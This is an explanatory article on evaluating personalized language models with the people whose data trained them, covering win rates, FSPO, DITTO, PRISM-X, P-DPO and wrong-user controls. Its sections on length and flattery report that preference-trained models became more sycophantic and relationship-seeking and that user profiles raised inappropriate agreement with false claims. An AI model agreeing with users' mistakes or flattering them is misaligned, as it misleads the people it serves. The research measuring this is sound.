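# Evaluating personalized AI systems with the people whose data trained them

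## Why the people a system learned from become its judges

A personalized AI system adapts its output to the individual user. Search engines and recommender systems did this long before chatbots were common, and the large language models behind today's chatbots now do it too. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial products that keep a memory of the user across sessions. A person's conditioning history is whatever such a system uses to adapt to them, such as their past ratings, messages, writing and choices.

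Developers who want to know whether the adaptation worked often go back to the people who supplied the history. They show each person two outputs, one from the personalized system and one from a generic system, and ask which is better. This kind of evaluation is called a same-user study. Its main result is usually the win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which people prefer the personalized output. The win rate is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because a system can win for reasons that have little to do with the person judging it.

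### Conditioning a model on one person

The simplest way to personalize a model is to put a profile of the user in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Most deployed systems do this, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* (2026). The profile may contain only age, gender and employment, or it may be a summary that another model wrote from the user's earlier conversations and ratings.

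A long history is hard to fit into a prompt, so many systems store it separately and retrieve only the parts relevant to the current question. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides this process into three steps: extracting lasting facts about the user from old conversations ("user is a Java developer"), selecting the facts that matter for the new question, and using them in the answer. Any of these steps can fail. In the paper's data, for example, a model recorded that a user was learning French after a single translation request.

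A developer can put examples of a person's past choices in the prompt instead of a description of the person. Each example contains a question, two answers, and a mark showing which answer the person preferred. The model infers the person's taste from these examples and applies it to the next question, with no change to its parameters.

A learned user vector is a short block of numbers that training produces for each user, and the system places it in front of the question as if it were extra text. In *Latent Personal Memory*, Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) store a person's whole history in such a block without changing the language model. Only people whose data went into the training, called seen users, have their own vectors. The system that Kirk and colleagues tested gives unseen users a generic vector.

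### From choices to a percentage

The win rate is the share of paired comparisons that a system wins, with a tie usually counting as half:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A system with 60 wins, 10 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 65%. At 50%, the raters have no preference on average.

An average win rate can hide differences between users that matter for personalization. If 50 people produce a win rate of 68%, it could mean that each of them prefers the personalized answer about two times in three, or that 34 of them always prefer it and 16 never do. In the second case, the system fails nearly a third of its users completely. The win rate also depends on what the personalized answer is compared with, and published studies choose very different comparisons.

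### Two studies

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to predict a user's next choice from a few of their past choices. The training used only the preferences of 1,500 invented people. A larger model, GPT-4o, read a description of each person and chose between answers on that person's behalf.

The team then recruited 50 real people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. On the first page, each participant read nine questions with two answers each and marked the better answer. These labels were the conditioning history, which was limited because nine two-way choices can distinguish at most 512 kinds of user. The second page had eleven new questions, each with one answer from the personalized model and one from a comparison model, in random order. To make the comparison fair, Singh and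 colleagues kept answers to around 250 words, removed formatting, and ensured that both answers offered the same number of viewpoints.

Participants preferred the personalized answers 68.2% of the time over the unmodified Llama model and 72.3% of the time over a version fine-tuned (trained further) on the same synthetic data. By the team's significance test, the probability of such a result if people had no preference is about six in a billion. That figure is somewhat too low because the test treats every choice as independent, although each person made eleven. The direction of the result is still hardly in doubt. But the test rules out only the possibility that participants had no preference, which nobody seriously expected when they were comparing two different models.

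The simulated part of the same paper offers a more informative comparison. GPT-4o judged answers in the role of the invented users, and the personalized model beat plain Llama 82.6% of the time. A pooled model, which learns from everyone's preference data together and has no information about who is asking, beat plain Llama 72.4% of the time. So roughly two thirds of the personalized model's gain over an even split required no knowledge of the individual. The human study did not include the pooled model as an opponent. It did include a fine-tuned model that learned from the same data, but that model learned by imitating answers rather than from comparisons between them, and it is a weaker opponent. It is therefore unknown how much of the 68.2% depends on the nine labels.

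An earlier study, *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), used writing samples. It introduced DITTO, which retrains a small model separately for each person. DITTO treats the person's own writing as better than anything the model produces, including its output at earlier stages of training, and trains the model to write more like the person.

Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them PhD students who already knew how to prompt a language model. Each participant named four email-writing tasks, such as asking an advisor for feedback, and provided two emails for each of two randomly picked tasks. These four emails were the training data. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and often changed nearly half of it, so the samples were partly GPT-4's work. For each of the two held-out tasks, five methods generated one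 email each, and the participant judged all ten pairs without knowing which method had produced which email. That made 20 choices per person and 320 in total.

DITTO's win rate was 68.8%, which looks like a twin of the FSPO result and is a different quantity. Each method appeared in four of every ten pairs, so DITTO took part in 128 comparisons and won 88 of them, against a pool of four rivals:

| Method | Personal information used | Win rate against the other four |
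|---|---|---|
| DITTO | four emails, by retraining | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | four emails, by retraining | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with examples | four emails, in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's own prompt | instructions the participant wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 alone | none | 27.3% |

Three of the four alternatives also had personal information, which made the test harder for DITTO than a comparison with one generic model. The GPT-4 rows, however, reflect a different underlying model as well as a different method. Shaikh and colleagues also compared the words that set the emails apart and found that GPT-4 relied on stock phrases like "hope this message finds you well." Almost anyone might like an email without such phrases, including people whose writing DITTO had never processed.

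The pattern has continued since those two systems. In *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025), 14 graduate students rated and commented on stories, then scored and ranked new stories produced by several methods. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants described their taste in screen layouts, judged eight pairs of designs, then compared the layouts that different methods generated for them. In *Personalization needs real human preference*, Prolific advertises a commercial version, with participants who will rate a model's output against their own history of using AI.

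### The case for asking the same people

Developers deliberately test a personalized system with the people whose data trained it. A chatbot with a memory will answer the same people it has learned about, so a test with them resembles its actual use. Testing a system on its training data is ordinarily a mistake, so developers still have to hold out the questions or the tasks, as both teams did.

The other argument is that only the person concerned knows first-hand what they prefer. Everyone else has to guess, and the guesses are not very good. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that infers a profile from papers the user picks and writes reports to suit it. Twenty-one researchers tried it and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Balepur and colleagues then asked four language models to predict which outputs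 the researchers had liked, and none did better than always predicting the more common answer. The human annotators whom Zhang and colleagues hired also had to guess. They rated personalized answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, but the answers were for strangers whose conversations came from a public archive, and nobody could ask the strangers what they preferred.

Even so, same-user studies are rare. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 personalization papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and found two that had run studies with real end users. Many of the others relied on invented users or on language models as judges, so it would be unreasonable to hold the weaknesses of same-user studies against the few teams that ran them.

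People know first-hand what they prefer, but that does not mean they know why. In a pilot by Balepur and colleagues, all five participants preferred a personalized report to a generic one. Yet they liked personalized and generic suggestions for what a report should cover at about the same rate, around 60%. The personalized reports also highlighted the passages the system had adapted, so participants could easily tell which report was meant for them.

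### Three claims that rest on one number

Researchers can cite a 68% win rate as evidence that the system suits the participants now, that the method will suit new people, or that the system is good for its users. They can easily shift from one claim to another without noticing. Singh and colleagues, with 50 participants, describe their method as a step toward models that "better serve the needs of all users".

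The claim about these people, now, stays closest to the data. In its weak form it means that they prefer this system's output for whatever reason. In its strong form it means that they prefer it because of individual fit, the part of a preference that exists because the system adapted the output to this person and not to someone else. Two threats leave the weak form standing and undercut the strong one:

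- General quality: the extra training may have made the model better for everybody.
- Topic match: the model may have learned which kind of answer suits the kind of question these people ask, which, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a pooled model can learn too.

Both forms suffer from demand effects, which are changes in participants' answers caused by their guesses about what the researchers hope to find. The instructions in the FSPO study, for example, began "This is a study about personalization". Inconsistency has the opposite effect, because people do not always repeat their own judgments and random answers pull a win rate toward 50%. A system that really fits people may therefore still get a modest win rate.

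The win rate alone cannot separate these causes. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, gives each output a score *r* and sets the chance that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A win rate of 68.2% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.76. If that gap is the sum of contributions from general quality, topic match, individual fit and the participants' guesses, then the study has measured only the sum. The same gap could come entirely from quality or entirely from fit. Separating the contributions requires further experimental conditions, such as one in which the system receives another person's history.

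How well a study supports the claim about new people depends on whether its participants were new to the system. FSPO supports it fairly well, since all 50 participants were unseen users and the model received only nine labels from each. DITTO trains a new model for each person, so its study is evidence about new tasks for the same 16 people, and readers have to judge how closely PhD students on Twitter resemble anyone else. Memorization is the particular threat to this claim, because a system may store the quirks of its users' data, including chance choices, and do well with those users without learning anything that would help with a stranger. General quality doesn't threaten the prediction, because a better model should please new people too, but it does weaken the case for collecting their data, since a pooled model could please them without it.

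A system that fits each user's preferences perfectly may still not be good for them. The participants chose between texts they had just read, and Kirk and colleagues warn that such short-term judgments reward flattery and attempts to build a relationship, which may cause harm later. Exposure to a system can also change what a person prefers, an effect called preference shift. This can explain little of the FSPO and DITTO results, because participants had not used the systems for long, but a chatbot that has been answering someone for a year may score well partly because it helped form their tastes. Balepur and colleagues add that people find it hard to predict whether a report will be useful. They recommend longer studies that record what users do, such as how much time a task takes and which citations they open.

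## What 530 returning participants preferred

The human part of the FSPO study left out the most important comparison for judging individual fit, which is with a pooled model trained on the same preferences. Kirk and colleagues included such a model in their experiment, PRISM-X. They brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers in 2023 and asked them to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model had a vector for each participant, learned from that participant's own ratings, while the pooled model was trained on everyone's ratings together. Participants preferred both to a generic model, by nearly the same margin.

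### The same people, two years apart

The ratings come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and collaborators collected in 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey and wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. They then typed a prompt, read answers from up to four of 21 models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person, so the rating histories used for conditioning are several times longer than the nine choices in FSPO.

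In September 2025, the returning participants had conversations about four topics: anything they liked, something tied to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The last topic was new. For each topic, a participant typed one opening prompt, read an answer from each of the four models and picked a favorite. They then chatted with the models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models had labels such as "Model A" and appeared in random positions on the screen.

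- The generic model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it.
- The prompted model had a profile of the participant in its prompt. Some profiles gave only demographic facts, and others added the participant's own 2023 statement and a GPT-4o summary of their history. Some participants got the 8-billion-parameter Llama here and others a version with 70 billion.
- The pooled model was the generic model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
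- The personalized model had the same starting point and the same ratings, plus a learned vector for each user.

### How the model learns a vector for each user

Kirk and colleagues trained the personalized model with P-DPO, a method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on comparisons. Each training example in DPO has a prompt x, an answer y₁ that somebody preferred and an answer y₂ that they rejected. Training looks at how far the model has moved toward the first answer and away from the second:

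m = β × [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant, set to 0.5. The margin m starts at zero and grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Training tries to minimize the loss −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m) is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The pooled model learned this way, with no record of who had made which choice.

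P-DPO brings in the user in four steps:

1. The system keeps ten blocks of numbers that all users share. Each block is as long as ten tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads.
2. Each user has ten weights, one for each block. The user's vector is the weighted sum of the blocks.
3. This vector goes in front of the prompt and takes up the space of ten tokens.
4. The model computes the margin for one of that user's choices, and training adjusts the user's weights, the shared blocks and the language model together.

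Only ten weights are therefore specific to each user, and they determine how ten shared components are mixed. Everything else comes from the whole group. Ten weights are easier to learn from 46 ratings than a full vector would be, but they also limit how individual the result can be.

The P-DPO loss has two terms:

loss = −α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))

The first term computes the margin with the user's own vector, u, and falls when the model, given that vector, favors what that person chose. The second term computes the margin for the same choice with u₀, the generic vector for unseen users. Because this term uses u₀ for everyone, it picks up what people tend to agree on. If two people choose opposite answers to the same prompt, their choices largely cancel in the second term. The first term can fit both choices because the two people can have different vectors.

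Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight, so half of the personalized model's objective was close to ordinary pooled training. That makes the small gap between the two models less surprising, and a higher α might have widened it.

### Most of the gain needed no knowledge of the user

All the measures that asked participants for a judgment put the models in the same order:

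| Model | Favorite first answer | Odds of ranking first, against generic | Rating, against generic | Weekly price, against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Participants chose among four models, so each would get 25% of the first choices by chance. Comparing these results with other studies' win rates requires converting them to two-way contests. Kirk and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.46 for the personalized model against the generic one, meaning that participants chose the personalized model 146 times for every 100 times they chose the generic one. If those were the only two options, the personalized model's win rate would be 1.46 / 2.46, or 59%. The pooled model's odds ratio of 1.31 gives it a 57% win rate against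 the generic model. Dividing 1.46 by 1.31 gives an odds ratio of about 1.11 for personalized against pooled, or a win rate of 53%.

This conversion assumes that removing the other two models would not change the ratio between the remaining pair. The full rankings offer a check, since every ranking of four models contains six two-way comparisons. Kirk and colleagues fitted an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to the rankings and estimated win rates of 59% for personalized against generic, 58% for pooled against generic, and 51% for personalized against pooled. The 95% interval for the last figure, 49% to 53%, includes an even split. The personalized model won 65% against the prompted one. A developer could therefore report a win rate of 65%, 59% or 51% for the same system, depending on which model it was compared with.

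Ratings rose by 4.33 points with the pooled model and 5.78 with the personalized model, so training on pooled preferences produced 75% of the personalized model's gain. Measured by prices, the share was 77%. For the choices and rankings, the share has to be calculated from log odds, the scale on which Bradley–Terry scores add up. It was 71% for the first choice and 89% for the final ranking. The corresponding share in FSPO's simulated test was about two thirds, slightly lower than with real people here.

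Technical failures probably make the 75% too low. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had more hardware failures than the others. An error on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main estimates correct for this statistically, but Kirk and colleagues also checked the results without the affected data. When they dropped the conversations with errors, the pooled model gained 5.33 points and the personalized model gained 6.23, so the pooled model achieved 86% of the personalized model's gain. When they dropped every participant who had met an error, that share rose to 93%, and the personalized model's lead shrank to 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Its lead in first choices hardly changed, however, so a small difference in the opening answers may well be real.

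With the standard correction for errors, the direct contrast between the two models is close to the usual threshold for significance on three of four measures. After adjustment for multiple tests, the rating gap of 1.46 points is significant (p = 0.035), the gaps in first choices (p = 0.054) and price (p = 0.052) fall just short of significance, and the gap in final rankings is far from significant (p = 0.31). Participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations were also somewhat inconsistent, agreeing on the favorite only 68.8% of the time. This noise makes the lead over the pooled model harder to detect, but it should shrink both models' gains alike, so it doesn't explain why the gains are so similar.

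The subscription prices came from a procedure meant to get participants to bid what a subscription was worth to them. Participants named their maximum price, and the instructions said that anyone who bid at least the provider's cost would pay only that cost. Participants who bid more than their true value therefore risked overpaying, while those who bid less risked missing a subscription they would have wanted at that cost. No subscriptions were for sale, as participants learned at the end, and 18.2% of all bids were zero.

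Participants' behavior favored the personalized model less strongly than their stated preferences did. After the first answers, the odds that they wrote to the personalized model first were 14% higher than for the generic model. They also sent it about 13 more characters per conversation, on top of roughly 180. The pooled model showed no such advantage over the generic one, but this is weak evidence for individual fit because the direct difference between the personalized and pooled models was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Behavior and stated preference favored the same model in only 30% to 39% of cases.

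The pooled model may have succeeded partly by matching topics, which needs no information about the user. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if participants came back with the same subjects and style as in 2023, the pooled model may already have been partly personalized. However, both trained models did about as well on emotional wellbeing, which the 2023 instructions had not covered, as on the three old topics. General quality explains this more easily than learned rules about particular subjects, although the pooled model could still have benefited from familiar writing styles, since a person's way of writing carries over to any subject.

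The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence about profiles in general. Participants rated its 70-billion-parameter version 6 points below the 8-billion one. If the two versions appeared about equally often, the smaller one scored less than a point below the generic model, and the larger one accounts for nearly all of the deficit. The prompted model also wrote the shortest answers.

### Length and flattery

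The first answers of the personalized and pooled models averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Participants liked longer answers. An extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds of being the favorite first answer, even after allowing for differences in tone and content. Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparisons with length held constant:

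| Measure, against generic | Personalized | Adjusted for length | Pooled | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the first choice | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Odds of ranking first | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating points | +5.78 | +3.26 | +4.33 | +2.54 |

In first choices, the adjustment removes the pooled model's advantage and cuts the personalized model's win rate from 59% to about 53%. Kirk and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign that adapting to individuals helps beyond making answers longer. The first choices fit that reading. The two models' first answers had the same average length, so length was unlikely to explain the gap between them, and the gap is as large after the adjustment as before. But the final rankings count against it, because both models end up with the same odds of 1.19. In the ratings, the pooled model still achieves 78%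 of the personalized model's gain.

Adjusting for length can also remove legitimate preferences, because a longer answer may contain something useful. In the full conversations, preference may even cause length, since people talk more with a model they like. The first answers avoid this second problem because participants chose among them before the conversations diverged.

Style changed along with length. Kirk and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Compared with the generic and prompted models, the two models trained on preferences scored 0.46 points higher on specificity (concrete content instead of platitudes), 0.50 higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned flattery), and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool). They were very slightly less opinionated.

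Participants gave higher ratings when the first three traits were stronger. With length and the other traits held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with an increase of 4.88 points in the rating, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. All three traits also predicted which model ranked first. Opinions made no difference to the ratings.

Multiplying each trait's increase by its coefficient shows roughly how much it contributed: 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.9 for extra length, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Together they cover about 6 of the 6.9 points that separate the two trained models from the other two, with sycophancy and relationship-seeking making up about a quarter of the total gap. The estimate is rough because nobody varied the traits experimentally, and an answer that scores high on one of them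 may please people for some other reason. Still, it suggests that most of the gain came from qualities that almost anyone might like. The pooled model, for example, could give an answer specific to the question without knowing anything about the user.

### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

The pooled model also became more sycophantic, so training on preferences can increase sycophancy by itself. Knowledge of the individual may increase it further. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, classes sycophancy as a form of over-personalization and distinguishes deference about facts, values and memories. An assistant defers about memories when the user mentions something it never stored and it confirms it anyway. A rater could easily mistake that for good personalization.

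Agreement is often the right response, so counting every agreeable answer overstates the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model agrees with a claim it should correct or qualify. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person, and labeled in advance how well founded each claim was. Fourteen models answered each message with no profile, with the profile of the person it was written for, and with the profile of someone as different as possible from that person in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity.

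The matched profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The mismatched profile had little effect on the rate. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions separated the profile from the message, the matched profile added only 3.87 points.

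This finding complicates the idea of individual fit. A system that wins more often with a person's own history than with a stranger's has, in a sense, adapted to that person, but part of the adaptation may consist of agreeing with the person's mistakes. A wrong-user control would count that agreement as fit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented people and messages designed to provoke the failure, so their percentages don't carry over to ordinary use.

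In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that the effect depends on the kind of conversation. They gave nine models the same questions with and without a description of an invented user, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers. On personal advice questions, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged in 70.0%, but it accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 26.8%. Personalization therefore made the models both more validating and more likely to challenge the user. In debates, where the user declared agreement or disagreement with the model's argument, the personalized answer was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs.

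Kelley and Riedl assigned their descriptions at random, so an arbitrary profile was enough to change a model's answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak effect of mismatched profiles in the other experiment, because one team measured warmth and openness and the other measured endorsement of a false claim. Kelley and Riedl had also reduced the advice questions to their core and removed personal details, which left little to clash with a random profile. The messages of Bhattacharjee and colleagues were aimed at one person, and a stranger's profile gave the models little to work with. Extra text alone doesn't explain either result. When Kelley and Riedl replaced the profile with neutral text in a check with one model, they found no significant change.

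In PRISM-X, the prompted model was the only one of the four with a written profile of the user, yet it scored lowest on sycophancy. Its answers were short, and short answers tend to score lower on this trait. Its users also talked about whatever they wanted and were not trying to elicit sycophancy. A profile can make a model more sycophantic, but in this experiment any such effect was smaller than the effect of training on what people had liked.

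How strongly people reward agreement depends on who they are and what they have to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries and aims to capture diverse values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Training on such data does not necessarily make a model sycophantic, and developers could find out whether it had by running the kind of check Kirk and colleagues ran on their models.

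### A good opponent and a missing control

The delay of almost two years is one of the best features of PRISM-X. The mood a participant was in when rating answers in 2023 had passed by 2025, so a vector that captured only moods would not have helped. Participants' experience with language models had also changed. The share who used them every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%.

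Participants' stated preferences changed much less. At the end of the experiment, Kirk and colleagues showed each participant their own 2023 statement about how an AI should behave. Of the 530, 92% agreed it still represented their preferences. Fewer than half edited it when invited to, and the average change over all participants was 57 characters. When the team sorted the statements by theme, the only theme that had become significantly more common was guidance adapted to the individual, which 42.2% of participants asked for in 2023 and 49.8% in 2025.

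These numbers probably overstate how stable people's tastes are. People who see their own statements again have a reason to stand by them, and many participants had asked for qualities such as honesty and politeness, which hardly anyone stops wanting. A participant could still want these qualities but come to prefer different answers. If that happened, the old ratings were a poor guide to the new choices, and PRISM-X, as a test of lasting preferences, underestimates how well a vector would perform with fresh data.

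The pooled model is the other great strength. It shared the personalized model's starting point, data and main training settings, so comparing the two comes much closer to measuring individual fit than a comparison with a generic model does. But the difference could also come from the personalized model's different loss function, the ten extra tokens in front of every prompt, or chance variation between training runs. A fifth arm that used the same personalized model with another participant's vector, or with the generic vector that training had already produced, would have held all of this constant. Without such an arm, even the small lead over the pooled model can't be credited entirely to knowledge of the person.

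All 530 raters were seen users as well. The experiment therefore has no evidence on how the personalized model would serve a newcomer.

When participants chose the first answer they liked best, they also had to choose the one that felt most personalized to them. The two choices matched in 79.4% of cases. The extra question revealed what the study was about and may have encouraged participants to treat liking and fit as the same thing. They rated the pooled model 5.54 points above the generic one for how likely it was to know their preferences, although it had no information about them. The extra question is unlikely to have biased the comparison between the personalized and pooled models by much, because participants could hardly tell which of the two was adapted to them. The difference in how personalized the two models' first answers felt was not significant.

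Finally, the models had only 8 billion parameters, which makes them far weaker than the assistants people now use. Kirk and colleagues expect profiles in the prompt to work better with stronger models. All four models also had instructions to keep each answer to around 50 words, which made the comparison fair but left little room to adapt an answer's depth, structure or examples to the reader.

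## Swapping in another person's history

PRISM-X had no wrong-user control, an arm in which participants judge the personalized model while it runs on somebody else's vector. The model, question and rater stay the same, and only the owner of the conditioning history changes. If participants like the output just as much with a stranger's history, the system's success doesn't come from information about them.

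However, one person's reaction to one swap isn't enough to show that the output fits that person. Some people give high ratings to everything, and some histories lead to better output for any reader, perhaps because they are longer or clearer. Either difference can be mistaken for individual fit unless the study design controls for it.

### What the swap isolates

Suppose that person i rates the version of a system conditioned on the history of person j, who may be the same person or someone else. The rating is a sum of four terms:

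rating(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + qⱼ + fᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall mean of the ratings.
- aᵢ is the rater's leniency, or how far this person's ratings tend to lie above the mean.
- qⱼ is the general quality of the output that j's history produces, as raters on average see it.
- fᵢⱼ is the fit between this rater and this version, which is whatever the other terms leave over.

The same sum is the core of the Social Relations Model, which psychologists use to study how people judge each other. Kenny (2021) traces the model to work with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s. In this evaluation, the raters judge versions of a system instead of other people.

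Now let two people rate both their own version and each other's:

| | Version from history 1 | Version from history 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | own₁ = μ + a₁ + q₁ + f₁₁ | swapped₁ = μ + a₁ + q₂ + f₁₂ |
| Rater 2 | swapped₂ = μ + a₂ + q₁ + f₂₁ | own₂ = μ + a₂ + q₂ + f₂₂ |

Add the two own ratings and subtract the two swapped ones. The mean μ enters twice with a plus and twice with a minus, and each a and each q enters once with each sign, so all of them cancel. Dividing by two gives a figure per person:

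(own₁ + own₂ − swapped₁ − swapped₂) / 2 = (f₁₁ + f₂₂ − f₁₂ − f₂₁) / 2

If a stranger's history has no particular fit with the rater, good or bad, then f₁₂ and f₂₁ are zero and the result is the average individual fit of the two people.

Take two invented raters, Ana and Ben, who use a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Ana's version | Ben's version | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating | 80 | 74 | 65 |
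| Ben's rating | 70 | 68 | 65 |

An ordinary same-user study would collect only each person's ratings of their own version and the generic system. Both people rate their own version higher, so its win rate is 100%, and its average lead is 9 points (74 against 65). But when each person rates the version built from the other's history, the average is 72. So individual fit accounts for 2 of the 9 points. The other 7 remain when the history is someone else's, perhaps because any history makes the answers more concrete.

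Neither person's ratings alone would have revealed this. Ana prefers her own version by 6 points, while Ben prefers Ana's version to his own by 2. Ana's version is 4 points better in general, which adds to her preference for her own version and subtracts from Ben's preference for his. Comparing their ratings of a single version doesn't work either. Ana rates her version 10 points higher than Ben does, but her ratings across both versions average 8 points higher than his.

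Kenny (2020) describes the same problem in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, for research on self-enhancement, the tendency to rate oneself too highly. People who rate themselves as smarter than everyone else may be smart, and people who rate themselves higher than others rate them may rate everyone generously. The solution is to remove both effects at once, as the formula above does.

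Ana's generosity is also selective, since she and Ben gave the generic system the same rating. Kenny defines a rater's leniency relative to a class of things they judge, which here is output conditioned on somebody's history. The subtraction therefore also removes any bonus a rater gives to output that looks personalized, as long as both versions look equally personalized.

With more than two people, each history has to be used as often for its owner as for someone else. Shuffling the histories so that nobody keeps their own, which is called a derangement, ensures this. In a study with paired choices, the terms cancel in the Bradley–Terry scores but not in the percentages.

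### A stranger's profile in a writing task

In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) tried a wrong-user control with real people. They recruited 331 online workers with experience in marketing, design or product work. Each participant took personality and creativity tests and answered an AI interviewer's questions about how they work, and GPT-4o turned the results into a profile. Participants then wrote a marketing campaign for a fictional lab-grown steak company with help from an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant was given no profile for 116 participants, the participant's own profile for 114, and another participant's profile for 101.

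Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the campaigns from 1 to 10, and those written with the participant's own profile scored 0.59 points higher than those written with the generic assistant. Kelley and colleagues also had the model compare campaigns in pairs and converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Campaigns written with the participant's own profile rated 80 points higher than those written with the generic assistant, and campaigns written with a stranger's profile rated 39 points higher. Only the 80-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03, against p = 0.26 for the stranger's profile), but this doesn't show that only the participant's own profile helps.

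That conclusion would need a direct comparison between the two profiles. The gap between them is 41 points, hardly more than its standard error of about 37 points, judging by the published p-values, so the experiment can't distinguish the effects of the two profiles. At face value, the stranger's profile produced about half the gain that the participant's own did. This share was larger among the best third of campaigns, where a participant's own profile raised creativity by 20.5 points and a stranger's raised it by 15.5, both significant increases. Creativity was measured by how far a campaign's themes were from the average.

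Participants don't seem to have noticed whose profile the assistant had. About 90% in both profile groups said it seemed tailored to their needs, compared with 72.4% in the generic group. Both profile groups also sent about two fewer messages than the generic group. This is useful in a control, because a belief equally common in both profile groups can't explain a difference between them.

Kelley and colleagues also asked participants to rate the assistant they had used. Those with their own profile rated it higher than the generic group did on trust, confidence, feedback, help and willingness to recommend it. Each participant used only one assistant, so nobody chose between two, and differences in participants' skill and leniency, which cancel only on average, added noise to the comparison between groups. All the participants also did the same task and had similar professional backgrounds,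 so a stranger's profile was seldom off topic, but people's chatbot histories are much less alike.

### Same person or same subject

Swapping in another person's history usually changes the subject matter as well as the taste it reflects. If Ana's history is about gardening and Ben's is about tax law, a system given Ben's history may answer Ana's question about roses badly because the history is about tax law rather than because it belongs to Ben.

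In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by replacing each history with control histories that resembled it more and more closely. Their task came from LaMP, a collection of tests for personalized language models. The model reads a news article and picks one of 15 categories, with six earlier articles from the same user as the history. The test set had 1,605 articles from 323 users. They left the language model itself (Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters) unchanged and trained an add-on that compresses the history into eight vectors.

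The score is accuracy, meaning how often the model's output matches the recorded category. The experiment provides evidence about how a swap affects performance on a task with correct answers, but it can't show what people would have preferred, because no one rated the outputs.

The replacements were of several kinds. A random user's history came from a derangement. A similar user's history came from a derangement chosen to make each pair as close in meaning as possible, according to a model that represents texts as vectors. A composite history contained six articles from various other users, selected so that together they resembled the original, and a stricter composite also matched the category of each article. Romanova and colleagues also tried giving the model only the names of the six categories, with no article text. Finally, they hid the history from the trained model, and they trained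 a separate model that never had one. The results are averages over three training runs:

| History | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% | – |
| Composite, same categories | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Composite | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| None, model trained without history | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| Category names only, user's own | 76.7% | 2.7 |
| Similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| Hidden from a model trained with history | 74.5% | 4.8 |
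| Random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| Category names only, random user's | 68.0% | 11.4 |

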